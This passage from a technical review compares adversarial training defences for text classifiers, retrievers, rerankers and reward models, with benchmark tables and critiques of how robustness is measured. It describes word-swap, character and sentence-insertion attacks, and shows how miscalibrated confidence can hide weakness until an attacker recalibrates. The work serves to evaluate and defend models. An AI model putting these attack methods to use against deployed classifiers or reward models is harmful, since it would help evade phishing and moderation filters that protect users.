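| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.26 | 97.45 | +0.19 | 0.12 | 74.5 → 68.7 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 91.56 | 91.16 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 96.7 → 91.4 |

With A2T, clean accuracy rose in six of the eight comparisons, and BERT's gains on IMDb and Yelp are each about 2.5 standard errors. So there is stronger evidence that A2T doesn't lower clean accuracy than that it raises it.

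These results contradict those of Altinisik and colleagues, who found that on IMDb A2T lowered BERT's clean accuracy by 0.90 points and raised TextFooler's success rate from 80.6% to 86.5%, even with the settings that A2T's inventors recommended. The cause is not clear from either set of results, but one possibility is the model. Altinisik and colleagues describe theirs as BERT-small in their discussion of limitations, although its clean accuracy with ordinary training is within half a point of that of the BERT model in the A2T experiments.

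Results agree more closely for A2T-MLM, whose replacements can change a sentence's meaning. In the original experiments, it lowered clean accuracy for both models on all four datasets. The largest losses were on SNLI, at 2.4 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa, both more than five standard errors. Wrong labels on some reworded sentences would explain the loss, since A2T uses the same training procedure with a better source of synonyms.

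The measured benefit of A2T training also depends on the attack. On IMDb, it cut the A2T attack's success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 12.7%, a much larger reduction than it achieved against TextFooler. On Yelp, TextFooler was slightly more successful against BERT after A2T training.

### PGD on four tasks and four encoders

Wang and Lin tested more tasks and newer models. In addition to SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, they used the paraphrase task MRPC and SciTail, in which a model judges whether a sentence supports a scientific statement. They also used two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions. The main models were BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a text-embedding encoder with 567 million weights. They attacked every example in each test set rather than a sample.

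The table gives the change in clean accuracy with PGD, followed in brackets by accuracy under TextFooler with ordinary training and with PGD.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | +1.10 (6.59 → 8.73) | +0.50 (7.80 → 8.79) | −0.55 (8.57 → 8.73) | −0.50 (6.59 → 6.59) |
| Rotten Tomatoes | +0.38 (3.94 → 12.85) | −0.75 (6.75 → 6.29) | −1.50 (9.94 → 5.35) | +0.56 (5.16 → 5.16) |
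| MRPC | −0.34 (2.32 → 9.86) | +0.52 (6.09 → 5.28) | −0.11 (2.96 → 3.71) | −0.41 (4.81 → 4.58) |
| SciTail | +0.29 (44.45 → 50.19) | −0.51 (42.80 → 43.27) | −1.17 (47.04 → 43.32) | +0.43 (44.97 → 49.81) |

Clean accuracy rose in seven cases and fell in nine, with an average change of −0.13 points. No change reaches two standard errors. BERT's rise on SST-2, from 91.54% to 92.64%, amounts to 20 more correct classifications out of 1,821 sentences, and DeBERTa's fall on Rotten Tomatoes, from 90.71% to 89.21%, amounts to 16 fewer out of 1,066 snippets. DeBERTa lost accuracy on all four tasks, which may indicate a real loss for that model, but its average loss of 0.8 points is still less than two standard errors.

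PGD training added little robustness. On every task except SciTail, accuracy under TextFooler stayed below 13% for every model. SciTail scores are high even without a defence, probably because a synonym swap can easily break the support between two sentences but rarely creates it. BERT became more robust on all four tasks, while the other encoders showed no consistent gain. Wang and Lin used the same default settings for every encoder, and those settings may suit BERT best.

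FreeLB and TAVAT did better than PGD on clean accuracy. Each raised it in 13 of the 16 cases, FreeLB by an average of 0.4 points and TAVAT by 0.6. The cases share test sets, so they are not independent, but the pattern fits the idea that averaging over milder shifts protects accuracy.

On the two sets of multiple-choice questions, PGD training left RoBERTa's clean accuracy unchanged at 71.24% on one and lowered it from 59.87% to 59.11% on the other. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack changed by less than half a percentage point on both.

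### A comparison that favours PGD more

PGD looks better in *Subspace Defense* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which uses PGD and FreeLB as baselines for its own defence. That defence passes a text's final vector through a narrow linear layer to remove the effects of an attack. All the models are BERT. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PGD | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, PGD | TextFooler, FreeLB |
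|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 92.1 | 92.1 | 5.3 | 17.8 | 34.7 |
| AG News | 94.7 | 95.0 | 14.7 | 36.0 | 33.2 |
| SST-2 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 6.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| QNLI | 91.6 | 91.2 | 4.7 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.9 | 7.7 | 14.5 | 11.0 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 91.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 | 27.4 |

Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points, which is within about one standard error on full-sized test sets. Accuracy under TextFooler rose by 7 to 21 points. On SST-2 it rose by 12 points, compared with 2 points for BERT in Wang and Lin's experiments.

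### Which settings differ

The benchmarks allow perturbations of very different sizes. Wang and Lin limited the perturbation's length to 1, but they took five steps of 0.03 from a random start of 0.05. If each step is normalised, the perturbation can't exceed 0.2, so the limit has no effect. Even 0.2 is almost 70 times the 0.003 that Altinisik and colleagues allowed. The FreeLB baseline in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) has limits between 0.15 and 0.6, depending on the dataset.

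Zheng and colleagues describe a PGD step that follows the sign of the gradient, so every coordinate moves by the same amount. For a 128-token text, a step of 0.001 per coordinate has a total length of 0.31. The same step size can therefore produce very different shifts in two papers. This may be why FreeLB was much more robust than PGD on IMDb and SST-2 in Zheng and colleagues' table, even though it should be the milder method at equal settings.

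The training losses also differ. Altinisik and colleagues tested a version of PGD that includes the loss on unaltered text. Zheng and colleagues train only on the shifted text, as does the software library from which Wang and Lin took their settings. Combining a tiny shift with a loss on unaltered text is the mildest training in these benchmarks, so it is unsurprising that clean accuracy did not fall. Zhu, Liu and colleagues used plain PGD with larger shifts and a step size of 0.04, and found that clean accuracy dropped by 0.8 to 3.6 points. Wang and Lin's settings and results both lie between these two.

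Attacks with the same name also differ between papers. TextFooler's success rate against ordinary BERT on Rotten Tomatoes was 82.1% for Altinisik and colleagues, 91.6% in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (the A2T paper) and 95.4% for Wang and Lin. The 13-point gap between these undefended models is larger than the effect of most defences. The A2T experiments stopped TextFooler after 5,000 queries per text and attacked 1,000 random test examples, while Wang and Lin used the attack's default settings on the whole test set.

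Newer benchmarks have mostly kept the old attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, a 2019 attack that ranks words by their influence on the prediction. It explains that the TextAttack library offers little support for attacks developed after 2021. Robustness to these attacks may not carry over to newer ones.

### What training costs

The training times below are multiples of ordinary fine-tuning time. The figures from Altinisik and colleagues are for BERT, and those from Wang and Lin are for RoBERTa.

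| Method | Altinisik and colleagues, IMDb | Altinisik and colleagues, Rotten Tomatoes | Wang and Lin, SST-2 | Wang and Lin, MRPC | Wang and Lin, social questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2.0 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| FreeLB | – | – | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| TAVAT | – | – | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| A2T | 20.3 | 11.7 | – | – | – |
| Back-translation | 2.7 | 1.7 | – | – | – |
| Label smoothing | – | – | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

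Plain PGD with five steps needs six forward and backward passes per batch, so it should take about six times as long as ordinary training. Three steps plus a clean loss should take about five times as long, but Altinisik and colleagues measured a factor of two. Their times may include a large fixed overhead, such as loading and evaluating data, which would reduce the ratio.

Word-level adversarial training is much slower than ordinary training. On IMDb, A2T took almost 27 hours, compared with 79 minutes for ordinary training. Using TextFooler for the same purpose is slower still. In a speed test in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, the TextFooler attack took 17,268 seconds and the A2T attack took 5,988.

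### How extreme confidence can hide a weakness

TextFooler and similar attacks look for words whose removal or replacement lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a classifier can make this search fail without being any harder to fool.

The effect depends on the temperature T, a number that divides the class scores z before the softmax:

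pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

Changing T changes the classifier's confidence but never its label, because the highest score stays highest. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "a dull film" with a margin of 4.6. Deleting "dull" lowers the margin by 2, and deleting "film" lowers it by 0.1. At T = 1, the attacker sees the probability fall from 0.990 to 0.931 after the first deletion and to 0.989 after the second, so "dull" is the obvious word to attack.

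At T = 0.1 every margin is ten times as large. The two deletions leave margins of 26 and 45, and both probabilities are so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. Neither word now seems to matter, so the attacker has to guess which to change. But any rewording that fooled the classifier before still fools it. A very high temperature causes a similar problem by pushing every probability towards an even split.

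An attacker who can see the class scores can undo this by choosing the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled texts, searching for adversarial examples with the rescaled probabilities, and then using them on the original classifier. Raina and colleagues tried this attack on DeBERTa with Rotten Tomatoes. Ordinary training gave 88.96% clean accuracy and 17.82% accuracy under TextFooler, and PGD training gave 88.24% and 19.92%. The table shows models with extreme confidence.

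| Model | Clean accuracy | TextFooler, standard attack | TextFooler, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low temperature at test time | 88.96 | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| Ordinary, normalised updates | 88.56 | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| PGD, normalised updates | 88.59 | 58.02 | 17.73 |
| ASCC, normalised updates | 87.77 | 54.32 | 15.13 |

In the first row, accuracy under attack tripled although the model gave the same label to every possible text. Recalibration removed the whole gain.

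The other rows show that the problem can arise by accident. "Normalised updates" means rescaling the gradient used to update the weights, not the input gradient used in PGD's search. This probably keeps the updates large after the loss has become small, so training continues to push the class scores apart. Comparing PGD with normalised updates to ordinary training under a standard attack would show a gain of 40 points, all of which disappears after recalibration.

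Plain PGD does not seem to have this problem. It raised DeBERTa's average confidence on clean text only from 97.1% to 97.6%, so its small gains in most benchmarks are probably real. With normalised updates and recalibration for both models, PGD was about 4 points better than ordinary training under PWWS and 5 points better under DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, but 1 point worse under TextFooler.

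Recalibration failed for the underconfident model, whose accuracy under TextFooler stayed near 21%. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack works best lowered that accuracy to 17.82%, the same as the ordinary model's. Raina and colleagues recommend recalibration as a minimum for every robustness test because the direct search is much slower.

Reusing adversarial examples made for another model is a weaker test of a defence than attacking the defended model directly. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, BERT trained with A2T correctly labelled 94% of the IMDb texts that TextFooler had altered to successfully fool ordinary BERT. When TextFooler attacked the A2T model directly, it succeeded 66% of the time.

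### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

The most robust classifiers in the benchmark of Wang and Lin used two changes to the ordinary loss that add little computation, rather than adversarial training. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct label with a lower one. With two classes and a smoothing coefficient of 0.1, the targets become 0.95 and 0.05, so increasing the margin beyond about 2.9 no longer reduces the loss. Training-time temperature scaling divides the class scores by a temperature of 10. A variant called TTSO++ uses entropy to adjust this temperature for each text.

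| Defence | BERT on SST-2, clean | BERT on SST-2, TextFooler | DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, clean | DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.54 | 6.59 | 90.71 | 9.94 |
| PGD | 92.64 | 8.73 | 89.21 | 5.35 |
| Label smoothing | 91.76 | 12.25 | 90.62 | 17.45 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21 | 15.54 | 89.96 | 17.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.71 | 41.63 | 90.34 | 47.84 |
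| TTSO++ | 91.76 | 43.27 | 90.24 | 49.44 |

Temperature scaling kept clean accuracy within half a point of ordinary training in these two cases and raised accuracy under TextFooler by 35 to 38 points. Training took at most 1.1 times as long as usual. Taken at face value, these results show temperature scaling to be far better than PGD on every measure except BERT's clean accuracy.

Wang and Lin attribute the result to softer, better calibrated predictions. But training at a high temperature can have the opposite effect at test time. To reach a probability of 0.99, the model needs a margin of 46 at T = 10, compared with 4.6 at T = 1. If the trained classifier is then run at T = 1, it is as overconfident as the one in the example above, and TextFooler has the same difficulty finding the important words. The benchmark used the attacks' default settings and reported no recalibration, so its results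 can't show whether the model was robust or the attacks' search failed.

A higher query count doesn't prove that a model is more robust either, although Wang and Lin take it as a sign of robustness, because an attacker who can't tell which words matter also needs more queries. TextFooler needed an average of 148 queries per text against BERT with temperature scaling on SST-2, compared with 90 against ordinary BERT.

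Part of the benefit remains after recalibration. Raina and colleagues, who proposed the method, trained DeBERTa at T = 200 on Rotten Tomatoes and recalibrated it before the attack. Accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for the same model trained at T = 1. This gain of 8 points is much smaller than the 38 points for DeBERTa in the table, though the two experiments used different temperatures and training procedures. The gain is also uncertain, since the score at T = 200 had a spread of 4.6 points. The gain was 10 points under PWWS and 14 under DeepWordBug.

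Clean accuracy fell from 88.56% to 87.55% in the same experiment. High-temperature training also lowered it by 0.7 to 1.4 points for PGD, FreeLB and ASCC. These losses are small relative to the sampling error on 1,066 snippets, but they don't support the claim that the method preserves clean accuracy.

Another reason for caution is that temperature scaling raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler by only about 1 point on the multiple-choice questions, from 57.98% to 59.21% in one comparison and from 48.24% to 49.12% in another. TextFooler made 16 or fewer queries per question on average, so a misleading search may have mattered less. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

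The advantage of TTSO++ over a fixed temperature is doubtful too. TTSO++ sets the temperature to 10 plus half the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With two classes the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature varies only between 10 and 10.35. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain much of the improvement from 41.63% to 43.27% on SST-2, which is about one standard error.

Label smoothing is less open to this objection, because it limits the margin instead of enlarging it. The underconfident model of Raina and colleagues had an average confidence of 50.0001%, while a model smoothed with a target of 0.95 still leaves an attacker plenty of variation to observe. Label smoothing's gains of 6 to 9 points in the table are therefore more plausible, but they were also measured under attacks without recalibration.

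## Results on applied classifiers and larger models

Researchers usually test these defences on film reviews, where the classes are roughly equal in size and few people have a reason to fool the classifier. Most messages that reach a phishing filter or moderation system are harmless, but some senders reword theirs to get past it. Results on such tasks, and on newer models with up to 8 billion weights, are broadly similar to those on film reviews. Training on small embedding shifts rarely lowers average performance by much, but gives little protection when an attacker changes or adds words.

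### Phishing emails with damaged characters

In *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, Sajad U P (2025) trained DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, on a public collection of about 18,650 emails, 39% of them phishing. The embedding defence takes a single gradient step, as in Miyato and colleagues' method. The step has a length of 0.01, and the adversarial loss has half the weight of the clean loss. Character-noise training instead inserts, deletes or replaces about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training emails, often using lookalikes such as "0" for "o". The test altered increasing shares of the characters in much the same way.

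| Training | Unaltered | 5% of characters | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0 | 94.3 | 84.2 | 54.5 |
| One-step embedding shifts | 98.0 | 95.8 | 87.8 | 60.5 |
| Character noise | 97.9 | 97.0 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Both | 98.1 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

The clean scores differ by at most 0.2 points, or about six of the 2,800 test emails. That is less than the standard error of a single score, so the embedding defence did not measurably reduce clean accuracy here. Its benefit grew from 1.5 points at 5% damage to 6.0 points at 20%. But about 61% of the emails are legitimate, so at 20% damage the embedding-trained classifier was no more accurate than one that labels every email legitimate.

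Character noise helped far more. Adding embedding shifts to the character noise gained another 1.6 points at 20% damage. That is a little over two standard errors, but each score comes from a single random seed. The test also favours the character-noise defence, because training and testing use the same kind of damage. And the damage is random, whereas a phisher would choose which words to misspell or would reword the email.

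### Harmful posts and a claim about gradient penalties

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, ran optimised attacks on classifiers for hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. The table gives attack success rates on PHEME, a collection of 6,425 tweets, 37% of them rumours. DeepWordBug changes characters, and TFAdjusted is a stricter version of TextFooler. TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text, and ExplainDrive alters whatever an explanation method ranks as most important. All the classifiers are BERT models, and the figures are averages over 20 repetitions.

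| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.86 | 58.28 | 43.60 | 74.95 |
| FIM penalty | 56.53 | 59.05 | 52.26 | 72.85 |
| One-step embedding shifts | 56.32 | 57.07 | 43.63 | 72.12 |
| Altered texts in the training data | 50.64 | 48.70 | 39.67 | 63.41 |
| Averaging over rewritten versions | 16.02 | 16.36 | 23.34 | 31.91 |

Chai and colleagues write that gradient and Lipschitz penalties are less effective on text because text is discrete. A Lipschitz penalty limits how fast a model's output can change anywhere, not only at the training examples. Their examples of both penalties come from work on images, and they tested neither. The closest method they tested is FIM, which penalises the gradient directions to which the model is most sensitive. It hardly changed three of the attack success rates and raised TREPAT's by almost 9 points. This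 is consistent with their claim but doesn't test it, since an ordinary input-gradient penalty might behave differently. One-step embedding training did little better than no defence, so these results don't give a reason to prefer it to a penalty.

The averaging defence works when the classifier runs. A language model rewrites the post N times, the classifier scores the original and every rewritten version, and the average score decides the label. If each score has variance σ² and the expected score lies a distance δ on the correct side of the threshold, Chai and colleagues calculate that the probability of a correct label is at least

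1 − σ²/((N + 1)δ²)

With σ = δ = 0.2 and nine rewritten versions, the guarantee is 90%. The formula assumes that the scores vary independently, but a classifier will often repeat its mistakes across ten versions of the same post. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee would fall to 45%.

Their full detector, ARHOCD, combines five classifiers with learned weights and adversarial training. On PHEME, it was 85.6% accurate under the kinds of attack used in training and 82.9% accurate under ExplainDrive, an attack not used in training. ExplainDrive succeeded against it 13.2% of the time, compared with 26.4% for embedding training extended to five classifiers and several versions of each text. This comparison appears to reuse one fixed set of altered posts for all the detectors, so it may overstate their robustness. The main comparisons also measure only performance under attack,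 so they don't show whether embedding training or FIM lowered clean accuracy.

### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that give a text a score instead of a label. A retriever searches a large collection for passages relevant to a query. A reranker reads the query with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Most of the attacks succeed when a worse text outscores a better one. The retriever uses BERT, the reranker uses Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, and the main reward model uses Llama 3.2 with 3 billion.

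Their version of PGD takes a single gradient step and includes the clean loss. Word-swap training replaces tokens with ones that the gradient suggests will raise the score, a technique called HotFlip. Insertion training adds unrelated sentences, or for the search models the query itself. For swaps and inserted sentences, the extra loss is

w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

where s is the score, x the original text, x′ the altered one and w the strength of training. If an inserted sentence raises the score from 0.60 to 0.75, the extra loss is 0.0225w. If the score falls, there is no extra loss.

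Tamber and colleagues chose the medium strength of each method to minimize loss on unaltered development data. They chose weak and strong settings around it that were meant to keep this loss below that of ordinary training. These choices made a large drop in effectiveness unlikely. The experiment can show that some settings add robustness while largely preserving effectiveness, but not how much effectiveness would fall with much stronger training.

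The next table lists results at weak, medium and strong settings, in that order. For the retriever and reranker, task effectiveness is NDCG@10, averaged over 12 test sets. This score out of 100 is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. For the reward model, task effectiveness is the percentage of comparisons in which the model scores the better answer higher. The swap column gives the average number of edits an attacker needed when a masked language model proposed the replacements, as in BAE. Failed attacks count as 512 edits. The last column shows how often adding an unrelated sentence to a good text raised its score.

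| Model and training | Task effectiveness | Swaps needed | Inserted sentences, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ordinary | 57.0 | 33.9 | 31.2 |
| Retriever, PGD | 57.4 / 58.1 / 57.3 | 35.9 / 36.2 / 41.2 | 30.8 / 28.2 / 27.0 |
| Retriever, word swaps | 57.1 / 56.8 / 56.3 | 34.0 / 35.2 / 38.8 | 31.2 / 30.2 / 28.1 |
| Retriever, insertion | 57.0 / 57.0 / 56.8 | 35.2 / 33.9 / 36.4 | 18.1 / 10.2 / 4.5 |
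| Reranker, ordinary | 61.5 | 87.6 | 21.1 |
| Reranker, PGD | 61.6 / 62.2 / 62.8 | 92.1 / 90.9 / 102 | 19.3 / 20.1 / 20.5 |
| Reranker, word swaps | 61.5 / 61.5 / 61.7 | 112 / 111 / 107 | 22.4 / 21.8 / 18.6 |
| Reranker, insertion | 61.4 / 61.9 / 61.4 | 82.3 / 82.5 / 79.9 | 0.5 / 0.2 / 0.4 |
| Reward model, ordinary | 63.3 | 48.6 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, PGD | 63.3 / 63.3 / 62.8 | 58.2 / 65.8 / 66.5 | 4.0 / 2.0 / 4.0 |
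| Reward model, word swaps | 62.7 / 63.2 / 62.8 | 52.3 / 76.2 / 140 | 2.3 / 2.0 / 1.0 |
| Reward model, insertion | 63.5 / 63.4 / 64.3 | 58.7 / 73.5 / 67.9 | 0.4 / 0.03 / 0.02 |

Average effectiveness never fell by more than 0.7 points. PGD raised it for both search models at every strength and lowered it only for the reward model at the strong setting. But even strong PGD used small shifts, limited to 0.016 for the retriever and 0.0005 for the reward model. Shifts in the sentiment experiments could total 0.4, although embedding scales differ between models.

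The retriever's average also doesn't show a large loss on one dataset. Under strong PGD, its score on Natural Questions, one of its four training datasets, fell from 51.6 to 42.5. Scores rose by 2.0 points on HotpotQA and 3.1 on FEVER, the two other training datasets with test sets of the same name, and gains elsewhere lifted the average slightly above that of ordinary training. The strong setting would be a poor choice for someone whose users ask questions like those in Natural Questions.

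PGD training made attackers work somewhat harder but rarely stopped them. With up to 512 rounds of edits, the masked-model attack succeeded at least 93% of the time against every PGD-trained model. Some defences look much better when the attacker has a smaller budget. When the attacker made simple character and word edits for at most 128 rounds, training the retriever on such edits cut the success rate from 72% to 9%. With 512 rounds and a wider search, the same training cut the success rate only from 99.7% to 78%.

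These success rates overstate the models' weakness in one respect, because the attacker may replace any word in the irrelevant text without preserving its meaning. In one example, a passage about trees ranked first for a query about caffeine after 113 word swaps, but by then it discussed coffee cravings, so ranking it higher was partly justified.

PGD had a clearer weakness against inserted content, which is understandable because it shifts the tokens already in a text and never adds any. Strong PGD lowered the success rate of inserted sentences from 31.2% to 27.0% for the retriever and hardly at all for the reranker, and it raised the rate for the reward model. When the query was inserted into an irrelevant passage, the strong PGD reranker ranked that passage first 4.9% of the time, up from 3.1% with ordinary training. Word-swap training, simple edits and paraphrases gave no reliable protection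 either. Insertion training almost eliminated the problem for the reranker and reward model, but it made the reranker easier to attack with word swaps.

Combining PGD, word swaps, simple edits and insertion protected against more of these attacks. At medium strength, the combined reranker scored 62.4, attacks on it needed 116 masked-model swaps, and 0.3% of inserted sentences succeeded. Tamber and colleagues then used combined reward models to train a chatbot with 8 billion weights. A chatbot in training acts somewhat like an adversary because it learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Another language model judged the results and preferred the chatbots trained with the medium-strength robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons and those trained with the ordinary one in 40% to 43%; the rest were ties. It is unknown how much of this improvement came from PGD.

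### Does a larger model help?

Size alone did not make reward models robust. Tamber and colleagues attacked three published models from the same series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, which to their knowledge had no adversarial training. The masked-model attack needed an average of 111, 180 and 118 swaps, and inserted sentences succeeded most often against the largest model. Combined adversarial training at medium strength changed average accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9% for their own 3-billion-weight reward model and from 66.9% to 67.8% for one with 8 billion. The larger model showed no sign of losing more accuracy, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Tamber and colleagues note that earlier PGD-style training of models that generate text often improved robustness but somewhat reduced performance.

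Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, found that fine-tuning a classifier on a second task often made it easier to attack, but less so for larger models of the same family. They trained classifiers to recognise hate speech, political bias or gender bias, then fine-tuned them on 600 examples of another of these tasks. Averaged over the three tasks and two attacks, the attack success rate rose by 6.4 percentage points for BERT-base and by 1.6 for BERT-large.

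Without the extra stage, the largest models were no safer than the smaller ones. Attacks succeeded 49% to 56% of the time against the three models with more than a billion weights and 40% to 49% of the time against the seven smaller ones. The comparison is imperfect because Turbal and colleagues used LoRA for the large models and ordinary fine-tuning for the small ones. None of the ten models had adversarial training.

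In a separate experiment, Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on the three tasks in turn, with and without adversarial examples making up 10% of the training data. They tested it after each stage and again at the end. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under the A2T attack.

| Task and time of test | Clean, ordinary | Clean, with altered texts | A2T, ordinary | A2T, with altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
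| Hate speech, after its stage | 78.07 | 75.80 | 54.26 | 50.25 |
| Political bias, after its stage | 69.48 | 69.23 | 45.59 | 48.24 |
| Gender bias, after its stage | 70.92 | 68.75 | 50.28 | 48.38 |
| Hate speech, at the end | 69.94 | 69.78 | 55.04 | 52.51 |
| Political bias, at the end | 62.42 | 68.18 | 45.24 | 48.93 |
| Gender bias, at the end | 70.60 | 68.59 | 47.26 | 50.26 |

Clean accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons, by up to 2.3 points. With 1,000 test texts per task, the standard error of each difference is about 2 points, and only the 5.8-point gain on political bias is much larger than that. Turbal and colleagues conclude that the altered texts made BERT more robust, especially on the hate-speech dataset, but its accuracy under attack on that dataset fell in both tests. The two gender-bias rows should describe the same ordinary BERT model, yet its accuracy under attack differs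 by 3 points between them, so the measurements are noisy.

### The layer a defence perturbs

PGD can also shift the vectors inside a network. *Where to Defend?* (Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues, 2026) compared applying these shifts at three places in a small transformer that compresses sentences, sends them over a noisy channel and reconstructs them. Performance was measured in BLEU, here a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the wording survives, which is not comparable with classification accuracy. In one typical setting, training on shifted embeddings lowered BLEU on clean input by 0.086, and training on shifted encoder outputs lowered it by 0.26. Shifting the compressed signal barely lowered it but gave almost no protection.

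When Slim and colleagues replaced the decoder with a sentiment classifier, embedding training reduced its clean accuracy on SST-2 from 83% to 49%, because the network gave every sentence the same label. Each coordinate could move by 0.3, which for a 40-token input allows a total shift of about 21. Perturbations this large can evidently prevent a small classifier from learning.

### How overall accuracy can hide a cost

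A score of 49% on balanced classes makes such a failure obvious, but accuracy can hide it when classes are imbalanced. One of Chai and colleagues' datasets consists of posts from a white-supremacist forum, of which only 11.6% are hate speech. A classifier that never predicts "hate" would be 88.4% accurate on it.

Smaller losses in clean accuracy are easier to miss. Suppose we compare an undefended moderation classifier with two defended ones on 10,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful.

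| Classifier | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Accuracy | Share of flagged posts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90 | 99 | 98.91% | 47.6% |
| Defence A | 90 | 198 | 97.92% | 31.3% |
| Defence B | 60 | 69 | 98.91% | 46.5% |

Defence A loses one point of accuracy but doubles the number of false positives, which are harmless posts that moderators must check or that the system wrongly removes. Defence B has the same accuracy as the undefended classifier but misses 40 harmful posts instead of 10.

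The phishing results leave this question open. At 98% accuracy, the classifier makes about 56 mistakes on the test set. If all were missed phishing emails, it would miss 5% of the phishing, and if all were false alarms, it would block 3% of the legitimate mail. Two defences with the same accuracy could differ in this way. Phishing is also probably much rarer in most inboxes than in this collection, so the same false-positive rate would produce more false alarms per phishing email caught.

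The balance between false positives and false negatives matters more because attackers mostly want to avoid detection. People who post hate speech want it to look harmless, and few people reword a harmless post to look hateful. A defence can therefore lower the attack success rate on harmful posts by flagging more posts of every kind. To rule this out, an evaluation needs to include the false-positive rate on unaltered harmless posts and the share of harmful posts caught with and without an attack.

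Measuring recall on the rare class precisely takes more data than measuring overall accuracy. The forum-post test set has 1,032 texts, about 120 of them hate speech. If a defended classifier missed 12 more hate speech texts, recall would fall by 10 points but accuracy by only 1.2. At 80% recall, the standard error is 3.7 points, so a real loss of 3 or 4 points could easily go undetected.
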